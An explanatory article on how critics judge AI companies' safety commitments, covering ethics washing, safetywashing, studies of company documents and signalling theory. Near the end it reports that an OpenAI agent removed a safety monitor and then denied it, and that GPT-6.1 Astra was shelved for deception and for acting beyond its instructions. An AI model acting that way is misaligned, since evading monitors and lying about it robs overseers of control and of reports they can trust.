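# Safety as public relations: how users and critics see AI companies' safety commitments

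## What is a safety commitment, and why did AI companies start making them?

A safety commitment is a public statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) company that it will do something, or refrain from doing something, to prevent harm. These companies build the large AI models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The harms they promise to prevent range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most of these promises began as voluntary, and companies often publish them alongside warnings about their own products. The companies say this is what responsible developers of a dangerous technology should do. Critics see it as public relations, meant to make the companies look careful, sell their products, and help them avoid regulation and lawsuits.

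### Five kinds of commitment

Founding statements set out what a company is for. OpenAI published one, its Charter, in 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, including who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

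A frontier safety framework is a company's own written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities.

Companies also make joint pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release.

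A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, showed harmful answers from an early version of the model next to the released version's refusals.

Guardrails are restrictions built into the product, such as a refusal, a warning or a switch to a more cautious model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters that block detailed help with making biological and chemical weapons. A guardrail is a commitment only if the company says publicly that it exists. Anyone with an account can then test it, while OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a rival that is close to AGI can't be tested until there is such a rival.

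### How safety became part of a company's identity

OpenAI tied safety to its purpose from the start. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, it wrote of helping "the world build safe AI technology" and of working "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026). In April 2018, Clark (2018) told the US Congress that OpenAI's work included safety, described as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable. Clark also listed new algorithms, research tools and a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2.

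Anthropic's funding announcement called it "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, founded it with his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) contrasted Anthropic's label with the one OpenAI used at the time, "research and deployment", and put the $124 million at 6.5 times the average for a first large funding round. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) later explained that the company was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Safety now distinguished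 one competitor from another, and a laboratory that neglected it could lose staff to a firm that had made it a selling point.

Governments became involved in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. The White House pledges came in July, and an international summit at Bletchley Park in England followed in November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, making what a few laboratories already did close to an industry norm. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let US officials examine new models before release (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026). On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super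 Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

OpenAI's founding language also changed over the same years. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), written by the company's chief executive, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list does not include the promise to stop competing with a safer rival. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Altman also calls the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, a "misplaced worry".

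### Who the commitments are for

A single safety document can have half a dozen audiences, and each of them has something different to give the company.

Users and the wider public can give AI companies their business and their tolerance. At the signing of the 2026 accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "Safety is how trust is earned", as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Business customers can give large contracts, and they have their own reasons to read a system card. For example, a bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model will have to answer to its own customers when the model fails.

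Anthropic told investors that its second large funding round, of $580 million, would pay for infrastructure to "explore and improve the safety properties" of large models. By September 2026, the sums were much larger. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same week, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

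A believable safety commitment can help a company recruit, because few people know how to build these systems and some of them worry about where the work leads. Companies also risk losing the staff they have, as Anthropic's founding shows, since a laboratory's senior people can leave together and start a competitor.

A company may hope that its safety commitments will persuade regulators to give it more time, lighter rules or a hand in drafting them. OpenAI wrote in an essay on planning for AGI that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that major governments should have insight into the largest training runs. Three years later, OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with Altman's five principles, this time presenting them as a guide to how it engages in public policy. Critics fear that letting companies help draft rules leads to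 regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

Courts and public prosecutors also read these commitments. A written policy may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but opponents can also quote it against the company. When OpenAI planned to restructure as a more conventional business, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the authorities to stop it. The letter cited the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and not "the private gain of any person", and Altman's 2017 remark that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

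### Where the suspicion came from

People distrusted these promises before most of them had been made. In the late 2010s, companies and public bodies were publishing ethical principles for AI, and some European scholars noticed that the principles often appeared where they had expected laws. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policy makers who could not or would not regulate had chosen ethics as the easier option, and that it was a new name for industry self-regulation. Wagner credits the term "ethics washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018.

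Wagner's main corporate example is a conference panel on ethics, where a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The same speaker blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner also criticized the European Commission for planning to draw up ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of simply enforcing those rights. People can go to court over a violated right but not over a breached guideline.

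Wagner did not conclude that all ethics work is hollow, and proposed six minimum tests for telling the serious kind apart:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
- independent external oversight
- openness about why the organisation took its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing those and not others
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when they conflict

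The definition of ethics washing that stuck came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's expert group that wrote the EU guidelines. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policy making or regulation. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and 4 were philosophers. Metzinger complained that the draft no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines", meaning uses of AI to rule out altogether. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which covers their removal, another participant, Pachl, said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, had made sure the term was taken out. The lobbyist declined to comment, so the account comes from people who opposed the removal.

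Metzinger wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the guidelines were a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. He was harsher about technology companies. According to Times Higher Education, he warned university leaders that these companies were funding academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation.

By then the accusation had become common enough to cause problems of its own. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that technology companies were increasingly using ethics for show, but thought critics had begun to treat all moral philosophy as a communications strategy, ivory-tower talk, or a rival to political organising. Bietti called this ethics bashing. She saw moral philosophy as a way to examine competing policies, including company self-regulation, and argued that critics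 who reject it lose a tool they need to criticise the companies.

### From ethics washing to safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) applied the idea of greenwashing to AI safety. Greenwashing is when a company misleadingly presents itself or its products as better for the environment than they are. Scholl reasoned that as AI safety drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped. The post's example was a start-up that was training models to operate every kind of software tool and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may have popularised the word "safetywashing" without coining it, because one reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

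Safetywashing, then, means giving a misleading impression that a product is safe or that a company puts safety first. By 2023 contributors to such forums were listing the tactics they expected from a company that wanted the credit without the expense:

- picking whichever approach to safety is convenient and concentrating on that
- saying "safety" when the work concerns something else the public wants, such as a chatbot that is not biased or hateful
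- starting a safety team and showing it to the press, but giving it little power
- promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy

They feared that a company that can win approval by calling its work "safety" has less reason to do actual safety work. Some readers objected that the comparison with greenwashing gives the accusation too much credit. Outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of the right approach to AI safety. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction weak, and works on bias or misuse instead, is making AI safer in the ordinary sense but could still face the same accusation.

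The objection has some merit, because people use the same term for very different complaints. Scholl's readers mostly worried that companies were not taking existential risk seriously enough. After the Bletchley Park summit, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made almost the opposite complaint, that talk of existential risk was itself safetywashing because it drew attention from documented harms and had little to do with the safety engineering that nuclear power and aviation rely on. It quoted Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who called a safe frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) "an oxymoron". The paper *Safetywashing* (2024) has since used the word in a narrower, technical sense, for research that counts as progress on safety although it may be hard to separate from making models more capable in general.

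### Motive and effect

Some of these definitions depend on what the speaker intends and others on what the audience ends up believing. Metzinger's is about intent, since it includes the words "in order to". *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, likewise describes ethics washing as invoking principles "without any real intention of taking them seriously". But an honest enthusiast can create a misleading impression by accident. Scholl saw the difference between intent and effect in hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Some hoteliers surely mean it, others would care less if water and power were cheaper, and Scholl guessed that the signs do a little good either way.

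Whether an AI company's commitment is sincere is likewise a separate question from whether it serves the company or binds it. Even if Anthropic's founders meant every word in 2021, the words still helped to raise $124 million. There is no evidence either way about the motives of whoever drafted OpenAI's charitable purpose, but even if the drafter was thinking only of the company's reputation, the purpose would still be in the articles of incorporation, and the signatories of the open letter could still have held the company to it.

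A benefit to the company is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The Decoder read Altman's five principles as also justifying OpenAI's business decisions. That reading has some support in the text, where Altman writes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue springs from a belief in universal prosperity. But someone could write that out of either conviction or opportunism. To tell which, an outsider would need the company's internal messages and minutes, which seldom become public except through leaks and lawsuits. The effects of a commitment are easier to judge than the motives behind it, because anyone can compare what a company promised with the tests it published and the models it released or held back.

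## What do AI companies say when they talk about safety?

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, analyzes 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It finds that the companies spread responsibility for safety among many parties but leave it unclear who answers for harm that has already happened. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power and examines what a text claims, whom it puts in charge, what it takes for granted and what it leaves out.

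### How the researchers chose and read the documents

De and colleagues chose the three companies by their chatbots' market share. They dropped Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers, and left out Perplexity because they regarded it as a search engine. They used Google to search each company's own website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They collected the top 25 results per company, excluding duplicates, broken pages, marketing and anything by outside authors. The final set, collected by July 2025, had 38 updates (such as blog posts about policy changes), 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

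They then coded the documents, attaching labels to passages so that similar ones could be compared. De drafted the labels from a random selection of documents and revised them with Lima. The two then independently coded five more documents per company and refined the labels again. They repeated this step before De coded the whole set. Some labels described what a passage said, such as "Enforcement Limitations", and others how it said it, such as "Cautious Innovation". Finally, the team compared patterns across documents and looked for omissions and alternative interpretations.

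Three of the six findings concern what the companies talk about: responsibility, governance and risk. The other three concern how they talk: they claim authority, present safety as a changing and worldwide task, and use metaphors.

### Responsibility is shared, accountability is vague

All three companies accept responsibility in general terms. OpenAI's Charter, for example, says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". They also assign some of it to others, including users. Anthropic wrote "We know we can't do this work alone" and invited researchers, policy experts and other companies to help. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance, although it added that "ultimately it is companies and developers who are at the frontline of defense". Google also worried about people who "place more faith in its correctness than is warranted", and its policy on prohibited uses tells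 users what they may not do with its AI.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility from accountability, which they define as the obligation to explain and justify actual harm. Suppose a patient falls ill after following a chatbot's advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine. The company could talk about responsibility by saying that it tested its model, that the user should have checked the answer, and that the government should set standards. The patient still wouldn't know who has to investigate, who owes an explanation or who pays.

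The researchers' main example is a Google statement in which the company promised to "help shape responsible governance, accountability, and regulation that encourages innovation". Google listed the bodies and laws it had contributed to, including the EU's AI Act, but did not say who would face consequences when something went wrong. It was more direct about liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. It recommended "a cautious approach for governments", because the wrong rules could "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". It wanted general liability rules changed only after thorough research showed that existing law had failed.

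The companies can reasonably reply that courts and legislatures decide who pays for an injury. Google's position depends on existing laws being adequate for this, and few firms in any industry explain legal remedies on their safety pages. But this defence covers only legal accountability. A company could still say in advance who will investigate a serious failure, whether it will publish the results and what it will do for the people affected. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, which attached a consequence to a failure but offered nothing to anyone a model had already harmed.

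How much we can conclude from the gap depends on the search terms. The researchers searched for "accountability", so they had a fair chance of finding a page devoted to it. They didn't search for "liability", "compensation" or "complaint", any of which might have led them to documents about dealing with harm after it has happened.

### "Surgical" regulation and the companies' claim to authority

The companies said they wanted regulation, within limits. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly but wanted rules that were "as surgical as possible" and "simple to understand". It feared people would associate the regulation needed to prevent catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules". De and colleagues interpret this as resistance to outside control, expressed as cooperation.

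Their paraphrase goes further than the quotation. They say Anthropic wants regulation that is surgical, "not burdening companies", but Anthropic opposed burdens that are "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand". Almost everyone opposes unnecessary burdens, so readers learn little from the sentence until Anthropic says which burdens it means. Its lobbying on particular bills is better evidence of that than its essays are.

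The companies also presented themselves as the right ones to be in charge. OpenAI argues in its Charter that it has to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This belief is convenient for a company that builds such systems, though it could still be true. OpenAI also publicised its Safety and Security Committee, which advises on critical safety decisions. Four board members led the committee, including Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would be advising on. Anthropic announced a new member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as an independent body that helps the company keep to its public benefit mission.

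Google wrote that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, works best "in the vast majority of instances". It made an exception for contentious uses of AI that could transform society, where leaving the standards to companies alone "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues see this exception as another way Google reinforces its authority, because it leaves the company in charge of everything routine. They may be right, but they treat both Google's defence of self-regulation and its admission of the limits as evidence of the same strategy, so it is hard to think of anything Google could have written that would count against their interpretation.

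### Aircraft, nuclear power and safety that is never finished

Anthropic argued that "any industry where there are potential harms needs evaluations". It pointed out that nuclear power stations have "continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections" and that new aircraft go through long flight tests. Google suggested that researchers agree on standard paperwork for safety checks, "like for airline maintenance". It also looked back at how the world had dealt with genetic engineering, in vitro fertilisation and space exploration. De and colleagues think such comparisons make AI seem enormously important but manageable, and present the companies as heirs to the safety traditions of other industries.

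Critics can also use these comparisons against the companies. An airliner can't carry passengers until a public authority has certified it, and a nuclear plant can't run without a licence. An AI company that compares its work to flight testing is citing an industry where the manufacturer doesn't make the final decision on whether its product is safe.

The comparison with flight testing is also imperfect because AI companies say safety work continues after release. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It therefore releases systems gradually and learns from how people use them. Anthropic called its approach "still evolving", and Google expected the risks to "change over time". De and colleagues argue that stressing unpredictability gives the companies leeway for failures. The aviation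 industry also learns from failures in service, but independent investigators examine the crashes and regulators can ground the aircraft.

The companies list many risks, from bias and misinformation to biological weapons and models that deliberately evade human control. Google used household examples to explain how a machine can meet its stated goal and still defeat the purpose. A cleaning robot whose only goal is to remove visible dirt quickly, for instance, might hide it under the carpet. The companies also discuss practical remedies, though whether these work is a fair question. De and colleagues complain that the talk of catastrophe leaves such remedies "largely unaddressed", but their own section on remedies describes Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, its system for spotting coordinated misuse, and the companies' practice of hiring people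 to attack their models before release.

### What a close reading can and cannot establish

De and colleagues openly take a critical position. They draw on feminist scholarship that counts inclusion, equal access, transparency and accountability as parts of safety, and they want to discourage researchers in their field from legitimizing corporate definitions of it. By that standard, a document about testing for biological weapons is inadequate however good the tests are. A reader who thinks of safety mainly as preventing deaths could accept every quotation in the study and be much less troubled.

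The study is good evidence of how the companies frame safety, partly because the researchers published their documents and codebook for others to check. It is weaker evidence of how typical each pattern is. The researchers support their findings with quotations rather than counts, and much of their case about Google depends on one document, which is the source of the lines on liability, self-regulation, users' misplaced faith, airline maintenance and the cleaning robot.

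They acknowledge that public documents don't show what happens inside a company, that their interpretations can't be generalised, and that finding out how readers respond would take surveys or experiments. We also can't tell a company's motives from the wording, which was true of Altman's principles too.

### Word counts and the culture of AI safety research

Counting words avoids some of these problems, because two people who count the same documents should get the same answer. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. Eleven of those used it once and the other five at most three times, so the collection contains at most 26 uses. The yearly counts for "safe" and "safety" over the same period add up to 1,688.

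Most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release. Uses of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and uses of "risk" rose from 45 to 386. These are raw totals, so some of the rise may reflect OpenAI publishing more, but that can't explain why "ethics" stayed rare. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in its academic papers, where 31 of 180 used it.

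Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI used words about testing and risk more than words about justice and rights. They argue that this favours technical staff and compliance over affected communities and social scientists. That is plausible, but a count of words on a website can't show who had influence inside the company. They also conclude that they found significant "ethics washing", but their counts don't support this, because ethics washing involves talking about ethics for show and OpenAI hardly talked about ethics at all.

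Counts can also mislead when nobody reads the passages behind them. "Policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's 2017 articles, long before the company said much about government. Wilfley and colleagues checked and found that it was mostly a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its next action. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) has a similar problem. It counts words in technical documents about models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and finds 184 uses of "safety" and related words, 4 of "ethics" and none of "human rights". It also finds 7 uses of "accountability", but that total includes the word "account", which may have nothing to do with responsibility for harm. Only one of the 184 safety terms comes from DeepSeek, so not all AI developers mention safety often.

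This vocabulary came partly from outside the companies. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines AI safety as a research community with its own funders, student groups, prizes and career paths. According to De and colleagues' summary, these networks give authority to a fairly small group, favour some risks and methods over others, and could lead people in the field to think too much alike. The three competitors may also sound so similar because their safety staff learned the language in the same community before any communications department saw it.

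### How OpenAI's language changed after July 2025

Both collections end in July 2025. OpenAI has since rewritten one of its most important documents, the Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec is partly a set of instructions to the models, but OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it also contains "public commitments" about how the company trains and deploys them.

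In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed three goals: to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". Critics usually have to infer that safety rules serve a company's reputation and legal defence, but here OpenAI said so directly. This doesn't show that reputation came first, since OpenAI listed it alongside preventing harm and admitted that the goals could conflict.

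On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models now "take more consequential actions in the world", so they need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The questions that De and colleagues asked about the earlier documents also apply to this one.

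One of those questions is who is in charge. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. This is clearer than most of the shared responsibility described in the 2025 documents, because each party has a stated job and OpenAI gives itself the largest. But it establishes only whose instructions the model should follow, not who is accountable to someone injured if the model crosses a boundary.

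The Spec also used to call the model "the assistant", which is a role, and now calls it "GPT", which is a product name. The change is most noticeable in the list of risks, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares with the old one. The earlier version sorted risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one lists manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures originating with GPT. OpenAI is not on the list, so a mistake in how OpenAI trained the model would presumably count as a failure originating with GPT.

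That may matter less than it seems, since the old list didn't name OpenAI either, and a document about a model's behaviour will naturally have the model as its subject. In the new text, OpenAI also tells GPT to apply the same thoughtfulness to OpenAI's instructions, "including those in this document", which allows that the company can get things wrong. OpenAI has also kept one large responsibility for itself. In its March explanation, it wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously, because it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

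Some rules became weaker and others stronger. Mowshowitz found the list of "red-line" principles unchanged, including the ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, such as files a model deletes while doing something else, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz regretted this but cited a response from Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no practical difference. A new section requires GPT to support human oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down, and to report signs that oversight has failed.

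The moral vocabulary also changed. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, asked models to "Encourage fairness and kindness". The 2026 revision dropped instructions to love humanity and be curious when it retired "style guidance", and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Yet "honesty" and "care" are now main values, closer to everyday ethics than the talk of risk and testing that Wilfley and colleagues counted. These values describe how the product should behave, and Altman's five principles for the company, published the same year, include neither. "Accountability" has also become more prominent, and OpenAI put it in a heading of its June 2026 policy agenda, beside safety and security.

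OpenAI still admits that its models fall short of the Spec. In 2025 it wrote that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the same words from the new announcement. A week before that announcement, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Admitting that the models fall short is honest, and the Spec would be misleading without it. It also means that a model's misbehaviour does not by itself break OpenAI's promise, which is to keep training its models towards the Spec.

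## What makes a safety promise believable?

A safety promise is believable to the extent that a careless company would be unlikely to make it. Any developer could promise, as OpenAI does, to keep training its models towards a published description of good behaviour, so customers can learn little from the promise about which developers are careful. It comes close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that takes the speaker no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Economists contrast this with a costly signal, an action that is easier for a careful firm to take than for a careless one, so the audience can use it to tell the two apart.

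### What talk can do by itself

Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. An AI company that knows how safe its model is, and a customer deciding how far to rely on it, fit this description. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two sides want somewhat different things, the sender won't reveal exactly what it knows. At best, it reveals which of several ranges the truth is in.

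Suppose, for example, that a model's safety is scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and the company wants customers to think its model is 10 points safer than it is. If customers believed exact scores, the company would add 10 to its own. Customers would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and everyone would soon ignore the scores.

Customers can still believe a vaguer message. Let "low" mean a score under 30 and "high" mean 30 or more. Customers will guess the middle of the range they hear, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A company with a true score of 25 wants customers to believe 35. Since 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is, the company does best by honestly saying "low". But if it wanted customers to overestimate its model by 25 points or more, no dividing line would make its messages reliable, and customers would learn nothing from them.

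According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone sending a message can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the message is uninformative if one side's gain is always the other's loss. AI companies and their customers are somewhere in between. Neither wants a catastrophe, but a company gains when it sells to a customer who might not have bought if fully informed. We should therefore give some weight to a company's broad warnings about a model and much less to its detailed claims about how safe the model is.

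### How a cost makes a promise informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can pick out able workers when they can't observe ability directly. A degree can help them even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one, because others will then decide that it isn't worth the effort. If everyone found the degree equally hard to get, employers would learn nothing about ability from it, however hard it was.

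Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to any AI company. Publishing a safety policy costs 1, whether the company is careful or careless, so both kinds publish. Open review by outsiders costs a careful company 4, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless company 14, because reviewers will find problems that the company must fix or explain. The careful company gains 6 by accepting review and the careless company would lose 4, so only the careful company accepts.

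In practice, a careful firm might refuse a review to protect its trade secrets, and a careless one might accept because it overrates itself or expects the reviewers to miss things. Suppose 30 out of 100 firms are careful. All the careful firms and 90% of the careless ones publish a policy, while 80% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones accept a review.

| What the firm does | Careful firms | Careless firms | Chance that such a firm is careful |
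|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a policy | 30 | 63 | 32% |
| Publishes no policy | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| Accepts a review | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Refuses a review | 6 | 63 | 9% |

An observer with no evidence about a firm should put the chance that it is careful at 30%. If the firm publishes a policy, the chance rises only to about 32%, because 93 firms publish one and 30 of those are careful. If it accepts a review, the chance rises to about 77%, because 24 of the 31 firms that accept are careful. The review is better evidence because careful firms are eight times as likely as careless ones to accept it, but only 1.1 times as likely to publish a policy.

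The example also explains why companies publish policies that earn them so little credit. Every firm without a policy in the example is careless, so a firm has good reason to write one even if it expects no praise.

### From theory to AI developers

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It was mainly about governments avoiding misunderstandings with each other, but one of its three case studies covered companies releasing large language models. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that exposes the sender to a loss if it backs down. This differs slightly from Spence's idea, in which the sender bears the loss whether or not it keeps a promise. The two ideas are compatible because a firm that expects to break its promise also expects to lose something by breaking it.

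CSET lists four ways to make a signal costly:

- tying hands, which means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities
- installment costs, which the sender will go on paying in future, for example by letting others keep verifying its systems
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may earn back, for example by investing in models that people can interpret more easily

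Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until a rival had released something similar. CSET's case study on companies treated this as a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was on OpenAI's board when it was published.

Frontier safety frameworks mostly work by limiting what a company can do later. How much they limit it depends partly on the wording, since a company that says it "may consider" a pause has promised hardly anything. It also depends on how easily the company can rewrite the rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he thinks they need much stronger reasons for doing so than they now give, especially when a release is pending.

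To judge whether a safety promise is believable, it helps to ask what the company gave up for it, who outside the company could check it, and how easily the company could reverse it.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people asked of it without checking back for instructions.

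Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some sales. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so its customers already had new models to use. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so even a company that didn't care about safety might have held it back to avoid complaints. The cancellation is therefore some evidence that OpenAI cares about safety, but weaker evidence than if the model's dangers had been ones that paying customers would never notice.

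Outsiders could confirm that the model didn't appear, but not why. The Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day, which makes it a little less likely that this was planned publicity. Critics raised the possibility of a publicity exercise more forcefully about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

The decision was also easy to reverse, because OpenAI could retrain the model and release it under another name. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes. If OpenAI had fixed the faults by then, it acted as a careful company should. An outsider would need to compare both models' results on the same tests to tell whether the model had improved or the standard had dropped.

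A claim to have slowed training is even harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after a series of incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) to work on safety. That could be a large sacrifice, since rivals may catch up in the meantime. But customers can't see a slower training run the way they can see that a product is missing, so for now they have only the companies' word for it.

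### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has come closest to the open review in the worked example. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Outside evaluators are independent bodies that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work under this arrangement.

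According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto the findings METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain preset categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

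Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Like Access* (2026) has the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, it decides what they see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more, can publish without approval, and can say whether they thought any cuts were justified. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publication rights and also lets METR's staff watch how Anthropic trains models and how the safeguards work in practice. Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and, normally, details of how its models are built. It says that evaluators also work with its competitors, which creates a risk of leaks, and that a model's design seldom matters for judging its risks.

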